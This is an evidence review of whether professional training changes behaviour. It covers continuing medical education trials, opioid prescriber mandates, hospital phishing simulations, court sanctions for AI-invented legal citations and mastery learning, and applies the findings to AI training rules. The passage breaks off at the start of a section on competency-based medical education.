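In 1972, Derbyshire conceded that nobody had shown that continuing medical education (CME) changed how doctors practice. Researchers have since tested whether it does in more than 200 randomized trials, far more than exist for AI training.

CME has been studied partly because so much money is spent on it. Forsetlund, Bjørndal and colleagues (2009), in *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, note that it costs billions of dollars a year worldwide and that many countries require or reward it. Medicine is also convenient to study because guidelines often specify how a doctor should treat a particular kind of patient, and prescriptions, test orders and charts record whether the doctor did so. A researcher can teach half of a group of doctors how to treat a sore throat, then count the whole group's antibiotic prescriptions without giving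 anyone a test.

Early trials mostly tested whether CME worked at all. From the late 1980s, researchers began studying why some courses worked better than others, and increasingly measured doctors' practice and patients' health instead of doctors' knowledge. Courses usually affect what doctors are able to do more than what they do in practice, and affect patients' health least.

### What a typical course achieves

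The largest summary of these trials is *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021) from Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of health research. The review covers 215 studies of courses, seminars and workshops, with 28,167 health professionals, most of them doctors.

The table compares educational meetings, alone or as the main part of a program, with no intervention. The reviewers adjusted for differences that existed before the training.

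| Outcome | Median gain | Middle half of results | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases handled as recommended | 4 points | 0.3 to 13 points | 6.8 points |
| Share of patients with a good health outcome | 0.1 points | 0 to 4 points | 3.3 points |
| Practice measured as an amount, such as number of prescriptions | 20% | 6% to 65% | 44% |
| Health measured as an amount, such as blood pressure | 2% | −1% to 21% | 8% |

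Suppose 50 of every 100 patients with diabetes get a recommended eye examination. If their doctors attend a course with the median effect, 54 will get it. The median effect on patients' health is smaller, at one more good outcome per 1,000 patients. Whether four more examinations per 100 patients are worth the doctors' time depends on how much the examination matters and what the course costs.

The gains varied widely around the median. In a quarter of the comparisons, the share of cases handled as recommended rose by 0.3 percentage points or less, and in another quarter it rose by 13 points or more. The review gives a narrow 95% interval for the average gain, 6.6 to 7.0 points, but this does not help predict whether a new course will have little or no effect.

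Cochrane rates the certainty of these results as moderate. The main figures leave out trials at high risk of bias, which tended to report larger effects. Forsetlund and colleagues found that small trials sometimes reported unusually large gains, perhaps because some small trials with disappointing results went unpublished. Cochrane does not plan to update its comparison of training with no training, because it considers more trials unlikely to change the answer. It calls instead for trials that compare one type of education with another.

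### Lectures and interactive sessions

Course designers have long heard that workshops change practice and lectures don't. An important source of that advice is the 2001 version of the same review (O'Brien, Freemantle and colleagues), which covered 32 studies. Six of its ten comparisons of interactive workshops with no training showed moderate or moderately large effects. Only one of its seven comparisons of lectures showed a statistically significant effect, on one of four outcomes. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that lectures alone were unlikely to change practice. This was a strong conclusion to draw from seven comparisons, since a small trial can easily miss a modest effect.

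The contrast between lectures and interactive meetings weakened as more trials came in. In the 2009 version, with 81 trials, lectures had a median effect of 6.9 points and purely interactive meetings only 3.0. Meetings that mixed the two did best, at 13.6. Forsetlund and colleagues suspected that their categories partly explained these results, because many trials barely described the teaching and the reviewers had classified doubtful cases as mixed. They suggested it might be better to compare lectures with all meetings that were at least partly interactive, which would still favor some interaction.

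The 2021 version does not support the old contrast. Across its trials, lectures were associated with larger effects than interactive teaching. But this may be because teachers choose lectures for simple messages and workshops for difficult skills. Trials that randomly assign people to one format or the other avoid this problem, but Cochrane found only a few and rated their evidence as very uncertain. In one such trial, on drug treatment for acute diarrhea, interactive meetings improved prescribing by 1.4 points more than lectures, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

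"Interactive" may be too broad a category. *The effectiveness of training strategies to improve healthcare provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2021) covers 199 studies from 51 low- and middle-income countries, a little over half of them randomized. Interactive methods such as role-play made little or no difference. However, courses that included practice with patients had effects about 7 points larger, and courses held at least partly at the workplace did better by 6 to 10 points. The evidence was low in quality, and these differences come from comparing separate studies. The distinction is still useful for AI training, because a group discussion about hallucinations and an hour spent looking for them in real documents would both count as interactive, but only the second gives people practice at the task.

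### Whether longer courses work better

The 2021 review weakens the case for requiring more hours. It tested 22 features that might explain why some trials had larger effects, and found that shorter meetings were associated with better compliance with recommended practice.

The association between shorter courses and larger effects doesn't show that shortening a course would improve it. Short courses may have taught simpler behaviors, for which the review also found larger effects. Because the review tested 22 features, the association could also be due to chance. The review lacks direct evidence on the question. Its category for trials comparing other formats and lengths contained only two results on professional practice, from studies of 19 and 20 people.

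Forsetlund and colleagues had earlier combined length with group size, frequency, format and the source of the teaching into a single rating of intensity. The rating did not explain the differences between trials, but none of the 36 comparisons in that analysis was rated intensive, so the result has little bearing on intensive programs.

One trial in their review did test a longer program against a shorter one. Browner and colleagues gave some doctors a three-hour seminar on cholesterol and others the same seminar plus follow-up seminars, office visits, reminders and materials for patients. Both groups screened 51% of their patients. One group managed 33% of patients according to the guidelines, and the other managed 34%. The trial had no baseline measurements, but its results show no sign that the additional training and support helped.

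Rowe and colleagues also found that the length of training had little or no effect, in an analysis limited to courses of less than 20 days. They reasonably suggest that, because the courses covered different amounts of material, their designers may have chosen suitable lengths. If a one-day course on one drug works as well as a five-day course on childhood illness, that doesn't mean childhood illness can be taught in a day. Their two methods gave conflicting results on whether length mattered more for some courses than others. Direct comparisons weakly suggested that longer training might help with a single topic, while the statistical model suggested that it helped when a course covered several.

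The evidence that attendance matters is stronger than the evidence that course length does. Both the 2009 and 2021 reviews found larger effects in trials where more of the intended audience attended, as one would expect if the courses worked at all. Forsetlund and colleagues add that doctors may choose courses on subjects they already handle well, so those who don't attend could have more to gain. This is a reasonable argument for making a useful course compulsory, as states have tried with opioid prescribing, but not for making it longer.

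#### How long the effect lasts

Rules on training also have to set an interval for repeating it. Rowe and colleagues estimated that the effect of training without supervision fell by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points a month and would disappear after 20 to 22 months. A separate analysis of the same collection of research, *How does the effectiveness of strategies to improve healthcare provider practices*, estimated a loss of only 0.19 points a month. At that rate, the median effect of 7.3 points that Rowe and colleagues found for group training would last more than three years.

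The slower estimate is probably better because it uses results from every follow-up point, not just the last, but its 95% interval still runs from 0.03 to 0.36 points a month. Neither estimate comes from training about AI, and such training can also go out of date as AI systems' errors change.

### How well doctors judge their own competence

Most CME rules let doctors choose their courses, which works best if doctors know where they are weak. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with tests, observation or other outside measures. Of the 20 comparisons in those studies, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive relationship.

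One of the inverse results came from a study in which 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants injected a simulated knee. The more confident ones tended to do worse, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). In another study, 50 Australian general practitioners rated their understanding of terms used in evidence-based medicine and then explained the terms to an interviewer who did not know the ratings. Their explanations rarely matched their ratings and never showed more understanding than they had claimed. In a third study, 17 British general practitioners with extra training in palliative care for children recognized gaps in their biomedical knowledge but overlooked 8 of their 11 most important learning needs, in areas such as ethics and communication.

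Some doctors judged their own abilities well. Among 178 primary care and emergency doctors, those who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox did better on test cases with photographs. But the count of seven positive results may be too high, because it includes a Canadian study in which doctors who considered themselves more sensitive to patients' hidden emotions were less accurate at diagnosing depression and anxiety.

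The review is limited because many of its studies were small, several involved only doctors in training, and the measures varied too much to combine. Davis and colleagues were concerned that the least skilled doctors often judged themselves least accurately, although the arithmetic described in the previous section may explain part of that pattern.

The results nonetheless cast doubt on letting professionals choose their own courses as a way to fix specific weaknesses. A New Jersey lawyer who wrongly believes she can spot an invented case may spend her technology hour on data breaches, though lawyers like her most need a class on spotting invented cases. A short detection task beforehand would give lawyers a better basis for choosing. Training alone may not eliminate overconfidence. In the knee injection study, a course brought participants' confidence closer to their performance, but they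 remained too confident.

### Credit for improving performance

Continuing medical education credit is not always based on hours. According to *Guidelines for Requesting Board Approval of CME Courses, Activities or Trainings*, a Massachusetts board grants one credit per 60 minutes of a course, but also one for a journal article, three for reviewing an accepted manuscript and ten for writing test questions.

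A more ambitious alternative gives doctors credit for examining their own work. The American Medical Association approved rules for it in September 2004, after a three-year pilot. AMA's *Performance Improvement Continuing Medical Education (PI CME)* describes three stages. A doctor first measures current practice, such as by reviewing charts to see how many eligible patients received a flu vaccine. She then makes a change, such as adding a reminder to each chart, and after a useful interval repeats the measurement. Completing the first stage earns 5 credits, the first two earn 10, and all three earn 20.

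The credits don't depend on how long any of this takes or whether it works. The rules require the doctor to compare the two measurements and summarize any changes, and the course provider to check the paperwork, but they set no level that the doctor must reach. A doctor whose vaccination rate fell could collect all 20 credits. The scheme doesn't require competence, but it does give the doctor two measurements of her actual work.

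The closest large body of evidence concerns audit and feedback, in which someone measures professionals' performance and tells them how it compares with a standard. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) covers 292 randomized trials, with evidence up to June 2020. Recommended practice increased by a median of 2.7 points and an average of 6.2 points, with the middle half of results between 0 and 8.6 points. These gains are similar to those from courses, and the two interventions overlap because more than half of the groups in the trials also received some education.

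Feedback seemed to work better when it covered a person's own practice instead of the team's, compared it with that of top performers, and included a plan for improving. Comparison with the average of all colleagues had no clear benefit. An employer that tests staff on faulty AI output could use these findings at little cost by giving each person their catch and false alarm rates, a list of the errors they missed, and the best checkers' rates for comparison.

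Many medical educators already assess more than attendance. In 2024, 95% of accredited CME activities in the United States assessed competence, 46% assessed performance and 18% assessed patients' health, according to ACCME, the council that accredits their providers. These percentages count activities that attempted an assessment, so they don't show how good the assessments were or how many doctors would have passed.

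### From recommended care to faulty AI output

The search for the 2021 review ended in November 2016, six years before the release of ChatGPT, so it covers no courses about chatbots. The Pakistani trials of AI-trained doctors used written cases, and the 2009 version of the review excluded studies that measured performance only in a test, so those trials would not have qualified. A comparable CME trial would follow the doctors back to their clinics and examine what they did with AI advice about real patients.

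The CME trials give a realistic idea of what to expect from a course. If half a day of teaching typically gets recommended eye examinations to a few more patients in every hundred, an hour on AI is unlikely to make people read its output much more carefully. Checking AI output also differs from ordering eye examinations, because a doctor can see from the chart which patients have diabetes, but nothing on the screen shows a reader which AI answers contain errors.

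This suggests teaching people a specific check instead of asking them to stay alert. A lawyer told to "look up every cited case before filing" knows exactly when to act and what to do, and many CME courses give similar instructions. The 2021 review found larger effects when courses taught simple behaviors, and when they asked professionals to do more of something instead of less. Unlike "rely less on AI," looking up citations is simple and asks lawyers to do more. Deciding whether a plausible diagnosis is wrong is harder, and Forsetlund and colleagues found a median effect of −0.3 points for highly complex behaviors. However, they judged complexity themselves, and moderately complex behaviors improved more than simple ones.

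It is also much easier to study how often people check for errors at work than how often they catch them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 54%, the median effect in the CME trials, researchers would need roughly 2,400 cases in each group, and more if each person contributed many cases. Every citation would count as a case in a study of how often lawyers looked citations up, but only false citations would count in a study of how often lawyers caught them. If 5% of citations were false, each group would have to handle about 49,000, and someone would have to verify them all to identify the false ones. Planting false citations would sharply reduce the number needed.

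## What people did after compulsory training

The trials of continuing medical education mostly tested voluntary courses. Compulsory training also reaches people who would not have chosen it. Three sets of records show how people behaved at work after compulsory training: prescriptions by doctors who had to study opioids, clicks on simulated scam emails by hospital staff, and invented citations in court filings. Records like these capture ordinary behavior, but there is rarely an untrained group for comparison because regulators and employers usually train everyone at once, often while changing other rules.

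### Opioid training for prescribers

Since June 27, 2023, doctors and other prescribers in the United States have had to report eight hours of training on opioid and other substance use disorders when they apply for or renew their registration to prescribe controlled drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issues the registration, which lasts three years. Prescribers report the training themselves, and ACCMA, a California medical association, told its members they would not have to submit documentation.

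The law that introduced this rule also abolished the special waiver that prescribers had needed for buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Training & Continuing Education*. This makes the rule's effect hard to isolate. If more patients received buprenorphine after 2023, the training, the end of the waiver or both could have been responsible.

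An earlier eight-hour course is a better comparison because the government stopped requiring it about two years before abolishing the waiver. Until spring 2021, clinicians had to take the course before they could prescribe buprenorphine. TechTarget reports that the monthly rate at which patients started the drug rose from 12.5 to 15.9 per 100,000 between January 2016 and September 2018, then stayed flat until October 2022. Ending the course requirement made no visible difference. Open Minds' *Relaxation Of Prescriber Training Requirements Did Not Increase Use Of Buprenorphine* describes a study of 33 communities that reached the same conclusion.

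The eight-hour training requirement was therefore probably not the main thing stopping doctors from prescribing buprenorphine, though the pandemic could have hidden a modest increase. The result doesn't show whether the course made anyone a better prescriber, because a count of patients starting the drug doesn't measure what their doctors learned.

Buprenorphine treatment increased in states that required more education than the federal government did. *Association of Selected State Policies and Requirements for Buprenorphine Treatment* estimates that, by the fourth year of such a requirement, a county of 200,000 people would have 333 more patients in treatment. One explanation is that many clinicians avoided the drug because they felt they knew too little about it. *High-volume buprenorphine prescribers* found no significant link between required education and the number of clinicians who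 prescribe the drug to many patients. This fits the explanation, since those clinicians presumably already felt confident. But a state that adds a training requirement may also be fighting addiction in other ways, and comparing states can't fully separate the effect of the requirement from the effects of those other efforts.

#### Painkillers

Prescribing of opioid painkillers fell among both trained and untrained clinicians in a study of the American military. *Army and Navy ECHO Pain Telementoring Improves Clinician Opioid Prescribing* compared primary care clinicians who joined a remote mentoring program on pain with others who did not. Prescribing fell faster among those who joined, but they had volunteered and were already prescribing opioids less often before the program began. Several national and military guidelines on opioids also appeared during the same period and probably affected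 both groups.

*Impact of an Asynchronous Spaced Education Learning Intervention* found a similar pattern among emergency clinicians. Opioid prescriptions fell overall, and further among those who enrolled in a course called QuizTime. The state's prescribing law and the electronic records system both changed at around the same time. Recorded prescriptions had risen around the switch to the new system, which may have made the later fall look larger than it was.

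Both courses were voluntary, so these studies are weak evidence about mandates. They do show that simply comparing prescribing before and after a course can mislead. Without the comparison group, the military researchers might have credited mentoring with the whole decline, even though prescribing was also falling elsewhere.

Kentucky made education compulsory in a 2012 law that also directly regulated the prescribing of controlled drugs. Chahal and Northrip (2019), in *Tackling the Opioid Epidemic*, report that one provider trained 8,893 people over the next five years and that more than 6,000 participants committed to changing their practice. They credit these commitments with increases in buprenorphine prescriptions and in prescribers' requests for reports on controlled drugs, but the new regulations could have caused those increases instead. A commitment made at the end of a course is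 also closer to a self-rating than to a record of what someone did.

Even if training clearly caused a fall in prescriptions, that might not be an improvement. According to *Opioid deprescribing*, some policies turned the recommendations in a 2016 federal guideline into rigid limits, and some doctors cut patients off abruptly. Some patients lost their care, and suicides and illicit opioid use increased. Counting only the prescriptions doctors avoid ignores the patients who needed the drug, just as scoring a detection task only by its catch rate ignores false alarms.

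Training may have a clearer effect when it teaches one specific action. In Maryland, a brief online module taught doctors to use the state's database of patients' prescriptions, which they could search before prescribing an opioid. *Impact evaluation of a brief online training module* found that infrequent prescribers made a median of two more searches a month afterward. The sample was small, but some of the doctors who improved had taken the module at least six months after the state made using the database compulsory, so the legal duty alone had apparently not been enough for them.

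#### How to test the federal rule

The staggered renewal dates could provide a better test. Some prescribers had to report their training in the summer of 2023, while others had until 2026. The date depends largely on when a person first registered, which should have little to do with how well they prescribe. Researchers could compare the prescriptions of early and late renewers during 2024 and 2025, when both groups worked under the same federal laws and guidelines.

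Comparing early and late renewers would require each person's renewal date, training date and prescription records, along with enough information about patients to judge whether each prescription was appropriate. Some late renewers will have trained early, which would make any effect look smaller. The comparison would test the eight-hour rule as a whole. Testing the number of hours would require records of people who took different amounts of similar training, and the federal rule sets one amount for everyone. State requirements vary. *Development of an Emergency Department–Based Intervention to Expand Access to Medications* gives Alabama's as two hours every two years. But states also differ in their laws and in the severity of their opioid problems, which would complicate comparisons between them.

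### Phishing tests at UC San Diego Health

Texas modeled its AI training rule on yearly cybersecurity courses. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on those courses. It analyzed the behavior of 19,789 employees at a large hospital system.

For eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month. It used ten different emails, on subjects such as a shared document, a parking violation and a change to the vacation policy. Employees failed if they clicked the link. They knew the hospital ran such tests but not when, and it had assured them the results would not affect their jobs.

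#### The yearly course

Every employee had to take a yearly course of videos and quizzes that strongly emphasized scams. Because people had joined the hospital at different times, some received a test email within days of finishing the course and others nearly a year later. If the course protected people but the protection wore off, those who had just finished should have clicked less often.

People who had taken the course recently were no less likely to click than people who had taken it longer ago. The odds of clicking fell by 0.2% for each additional 30 days since the course, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% interval nearly rules out protection that faded gradually over the year.

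Every hospital employee had to take the course, so the study can't show that the course was useless. It might have given people a lasting benefit or one that disappeared within days, but neither would justify repeating it every year. If the benefit lasted, people would not need to retake the course, and if it faded that quickly, they would be unprotected for almost the whole year.

About 16% of employees were overdue for the course in an average month, and they clicked about as often as people who had finished it within the past month. People who put off compulsory training may differ from their colleagues in other ways, which weakens this comparison.

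#### Training after a failure

The hospital also tested a second kind of training, which appeared on screen when someone clicked. It randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, and the material was either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

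Employees in the four training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group. After adjustment for differences between emails, their odds of failing were 9.5% lower, with a 95% interval of 5% to 14%. The choice of email affected the failure rate far more than the training did, as the results for four of the ten emails show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, training groups |
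|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The 1.7 points are the effect of the whole program, not of reading the material. Only people who clicked saw any training, and 44% of employees never clicked in eight months. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.

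#### People who finished the material

Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who were offered one and didn't finish it. Employees who completed a page of advice did no better than those who didn't complete it.

This may mean that interactive practice works, or that more careful people finish it. Ho and colleagues cautiously favor the first explanation because careful people should also have finished the pages of advice and then clicked less. But completing an exercise required answering every question, while completing a page of advice only required pressing a button at the bottom. People finished 33% of the general advice pages and 16% of the general exercises, so those who finished the exercises may have been unusually diligent. Randomly requiring some people to complete the exercise would show which explanation is right.

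The study also measured seat time on a very small scale. Each additional 30 seconds people had spent on the training pages made no significant difference to their odds of failing. Among those who received pages of advice, more time was associated with slightly more failures, and each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. People could complete several pages only by failing several times, so the higher odds probably reflect differences between people at least as much as any effect of the pages. The researchers adjusted for earlier failures, but such adjustments are seldom perfect.

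#### Why other studies found larger benefits

Ho and colleagues review many earlier studies with much more encouraging results. In laboratory experiments, people who took security training scored higher on quizzes and became better at telling phishing emails from real ones. But volunteers in a laboratory pay attention to the material, for 15 minutes in one experiment, while most hospital employees closed it almost at once. The laboratory gains were also gone after four or five months in some studies, and after one month in another.

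Workplace studies by Kumaraguru and colleagues and by Hillman and colleagues found that employees clicked less over time as training continued, but neither study had a true control group. Without one, a change in the test emails can look like learning. In the San Diego study, about 31% of recipients clicked on the vacation email and 2% on the login email. An employer that sent the first in January and the second in June would see its click rate fall by about 29 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything.

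Siadati and colleagues dealt with this problem statistically in a company of 19,000 employees who received random selections from 26 emails, and concluded that training did help people recognize persuasive scams. Kweon and colleagues studied 7,089 organizations in Korea and found that those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Of these studies, this one comes closest to supporting a requirement for more hours. However, an organization that can afford more training can probably also afford better email filters and more security staff.

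Randomized workplace studies of phishing training have found small benefits or none. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees. In a 15-month study of 14,000 employees, Lain and colleagues found that people trained after clicking a simulated phishing link failed later tests more often than people who clicked but weren't trained. Their later, smaller study found an improvement, but emails warning people of the consequences of failing again worked as well as the training. This suggests that employees probably needed reminders more than knowledge.

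#### What a test of hours would need

As in the trial of AI courses proposed earlier, a hospital could test the length of its yearly course by randomly giving half its employees a 15-minute version and half a one-hour version. With 9,900 people in each group, about the number available in San Diego, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 percentage points in click rates from a single simulated phishing email, if roughly one person in eight clicked.

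The hospital would also need to record how employees treated genuine emails, because someone who deletes every unexpected email will never click on a scam but may miss a message about a patient. Ho and colleagues did not study this or how often employees reported scams. A similar test of an AI course would need to record how often people catch problems and how often they raise false alarms, along with the date and length of each person's training.

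### Invented citations in court filings

Court records are the most direct evidence of how people handle fabricated AI output at work. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In October, Vaquill AI (2026) put the number from the United States at 1,492, about two-thirds of the 2,184 total at the time.

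The quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector* reports that AI courses for lawyers have multiplied, so a supporter of compulsory training could credit the courses instead, and the counts fit either explanation.

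Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin adds cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from his total leaves about 940 from earlier years, but Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 in late December 2025. Charlotin apparently added more than 200 older decisions after that, so the figures for recent quarters will probably grow too.

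#### Who filed them

About half of the people responsible may not be lawyers. An earlier version of Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions dated between November 4 and 18, 2025. Lawyers were responsible in 24 of them and people representing themselves in 24. The other two involved an expert witness and a judge. Two weeks of decisions can't establish the proportions for 2026, but a training rule for lawyers would not have applied to the people who represented themselves.

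The database also contains some doubtful cases. In one of those 50, *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, the court later accepted a technical audit that traced the errors to a human source rather than AI.

#### Lawyers who erred again or had already trained

Judges have begun sending lawyers to courses as part of their punishment. A federal judge in Texas ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI in 2024, and a bankruptcy judge there ordered six hours on generative AI in 2025. The best-documented example is from Pennsylvania, where the lawyer Raja Rajan had ChatGPT write two motions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc.* (2025), two of the cited cases did not exist, another was irrelevant, and two more were no longer good law. Rajan said he had never imagined that ChatGPT could invent cases. The judge fined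 him $2,500 and ordered him to take a one-hour course on AI and legal ethics.

Rajan later filed another motion in the same case with at least one more invented citation. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc.*, Judge Kai Scott (2026) fined him $5,000, ordered him to take further courses, and told him to provide proof of those he had already taken. It is therefore unclear whether he had completed the first course. Either he had and it did not prevent a second offense, or the court had gone more than a year without finding out that he hadn't.

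Either way, Rajan must have known that AI systems invent cases, because the court had already fined him for filing some. He blamed a deadline, the opposing lawyers and his lack of litigation experience. He also said he had checked the citations with an AI-assisted research tool, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026). Such tools can be wrong too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products. Since Rajan already knew most of what another hour on the risks of AI would have told him, he would have learned more from an hour spent opening and reading cited cases, the step he had skipped.

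A lawyer who helped train others made a similar mistake in Delaware. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that Richard Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of an AI search tool. He used the tool on a brief filed in January 2026, left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not verify the authorities himself. The brief contained invented quotations and legal principles.

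Rollo's response to the errors is more revealing than the errors. The opposing lawyers had pointed to specific passages, so he did not have to find the errors himself. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* that the corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. For example, it still cited one decision for a principle about company directors' financial interests that does not appear in that decision. Anyone who read the decision alongside the brief could have seen this.

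The court fined Rollo $2,500 but did not order a course, which it considered redundant because he had completed several and led training at the firm. He may have taken some of them after January, so the case doesn't show exactly how much training he had when he filed the brief. More than 200 of the firm's employees had completed its AI ethics training by then, and the court counted this among its reasons for not penalizing the firm. Completion records therefore helped the firm in court, even though the training had not kept invented law out of the brief.

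Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologized in April 2026 for a filing that contained AI hallucinations (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In its letter to the court, the firm said it had "comprehensive policies and training requirements" for the use of AI (quoted in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, Barago, 2026).

Not every lawyer in these records who took a course erred after taking it. In a New York case summarized by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, a lawyer was fined $1,000 even though she had undertaken training, but she may have taken the course after her error to show the judge she was sorry.

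#### What the court records leave out

These cases show that training doesn't guarantee good checking, but they can't show whether it reduces errors, because the database doesn't include trained lawyers who file accurate briefs. A firm of 900 lawyers with one bad filing might even have an unusually low error rate.

The number of sanctioned lawyers who had taken an AI course doesn't show whether the training worked. Suppose 100 lawyers were sanctioned for invented citations and 60 of them had taken a course. If 80% of all lawyers who use AI for filings had taken it, the trained lawyers would have been sanctioned at less than half the rate of the others. If only 30% had taken it, they would have been sanctioned at three and a half times the rate of the others. Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how many lawyers use AI, how many filings they make with it, and which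 of them have had training.

Brinsa describes a Stanford study that estimated how much AI-assisted text appeared in 127,518 civil complaints filed in four county courts in California and Oklahoma between 2020 and 2026. Such an estimate could provide the missing total of AI-assisted filings, but it would not show which filings were accurate or what training their writers had.

The database also leaves out errors that nobody caught. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a 2025 case in Connecticut, the judge said a lawyer's invented citations were especially dangerous because the other side had no lawyer to expose them. If trained lawyers more often work at large firms and face well-funded opponents, courts will catch more of their errors, and the training will look worse than it is.

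A better study would start with filings instead of sanctions. Judge Scott's court already requires anyone who used generative AI for a legal citation to disclose it and to certify that every citation is accurate. Researchers could draw a random sample of filings with such disclosures, check every citation, and match the lawyers to their education records. They would have to allow for lawyers who break the disclosure rule, who may be the least careful. If 1% of AI-assisted filings by untrained lawyers contained an invented case and training halved that rate, the study would need about 4,700 filings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software such as the checker Charlotin built could confirm that the cases exist, but people would still have to read a sample of them to find false descriptions like those in Rollo's brief.

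The education records would have to show the subject, length and date of each course, so a record of New Jersey's broad technology credit would not be enough. Even with complete records, lawyers who chose six hours of AI training might already have been more careful than those who chose one. Judges who order courses as a sanction could avoid that problem by randomly assigning one or six hours for similar offenses, confirming completion, and having someone check a sample of each lawyer's filings over the next two years.

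## Training to a set standard instead of a set time

A judge who orders a lawyer to take a one-hour AI course sets how long he trains but not what he must be able to do afterward. Under mastery learning, he would train until he met a set standard. He would begin with a baseline test, such as finding several invented citations in a draft brief. An instructor would show him how to check a citation, have him practice on other briefs, and point out what he had missed in each. He would then take a new version of the test. If he fell short of the pass mark, or cut score, he would practice more and try again until he reached it, which might take one lawyer an hour and another five.

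*Simulation-based Mastery Learning Improves Emergency Medicine Residents’ Ability to Perform Temporary Transvenous* lists seven features of the method. Besides the steps above, they include dividing a course into units of increasing difficulty and setting a pass mark for each.

### Central line insertion

Some of the best-known evidence on mastery learning concerns central lines, thin tubes that doctors insert into a large vein in the neck or chest. A misplaced needle can puncture an artery or a lung, and poor hygiene can cause a bloodstream infection.

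In *Use of Simulation-Based Mastery Learning*, Barsuk, McGaghie and colleagues (2009) trained 28 residents, doctors in the second or third year of their specialty training. Each resident first inserted lines into a lifelike model while an instructor marked 27 steps as right or wrong. An expert panel had set the pass mark at 79.1%, or 22 steps. None of the residents passed, and they averaged 48% for lines in the neck and 45% for lines under the collarbone.

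They then had two two-hour sessions of teaching and practice with feedback. On the retest, 27 of the 28 passed for the neck and 25 for the collarbone. The others passed after less than an hour of extra practice.

Experience had not brought doctors up to the standard in other studies either. *Should temporary hemodialysis catheter insertion remain a requirement of nephrology residency training?* cites a study in which only 17% of traditionally trained kidney specialists passed a checklist for inserting dialysis catheters. In another, none of 17 trainees passed, although most had inserted catheters in patients. Written exams can hide the problem, as in a separate study by Barsuk and colleagues, where residents averaged 70% on a written exam before training but only about 50% on the simulator.

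#### Results with patients

Residents who trained on the simulator later needed an average of 1.8 needle insertions per line in real patients, compared with 2.8 for 13 residents who had trained in the usual way. Complications did not fall significantly, but the two groups inserted only 46 lines between them, too few to reliably detect a difference. The residents reported these figures themselves.

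The infection results are more striking. *Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* (2009) covers 92 residents over 32 months at the same hospital. Muder's *Practice Makes (Almost) Perfect* compares these residents' medical intensive care unit with the surgical unit, whose residents received only conventional teaching.

| Infections per 1,000 days of catheter use | Before | After |
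|---|---|---|
| Medical unit, with mastery learning | 3.20 | 0.50 |
| Surgical unit, without it | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The comparison with the surgical unit makes it less likely that a hospital-wide change caused the fall, but nobody assigned the units at random, and they treat different patients. The hospital had also introduced a package of hygiene measures 16 months before the training began. Muder found the results convincing but could not tell whether the residents had become more skillful or just more careful about hygiene. A second Chicago hospital later adopted the training. In another before-and-after comparison, infections there fell from 3.82 to 1.29 per 1,000 days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Simulation-Based Mastery Learning Curriculum Reduces CLABSI Rate*.

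None of these results isolates the effect of the pass mark. Most of the 28 residents reached it within the scheduled four hours, so a four-hour course without a pass mark might have done almost as well. Relias Media's *One-Day Course for Residents Reduces ICU Vascular Catheter Infections* describes a fixed-length course that was also followed by fewer infections. A fair test would randomly assign residents to the same teaching with or without a required pass.

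The pass mark matters more when many people miss it at first. In *Simulation‐Based Mastery Learning Improves Emergency Medicine Residents' Ability to Perform Emergency Cricothyrotomy*, 56 residents learned to open a blocked airway through the neck, and a panel set the pass mark at 26 of 27 steps. After the initial training, 23 residents needed more practice to reach it. A fixed-length course that ended there would have sent them back to work below the standard.

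### Competence by Design

Competency-based medical education extends this approach to years of training. Traditional programs assume residents will be competent after a set period. *Designing and Implementing a Competency-Based Training Program for Anesthesiology Residents* explains that competency-based programs first define the abilities a doctor needs, so some residents may take longer than usual and others may finish early.

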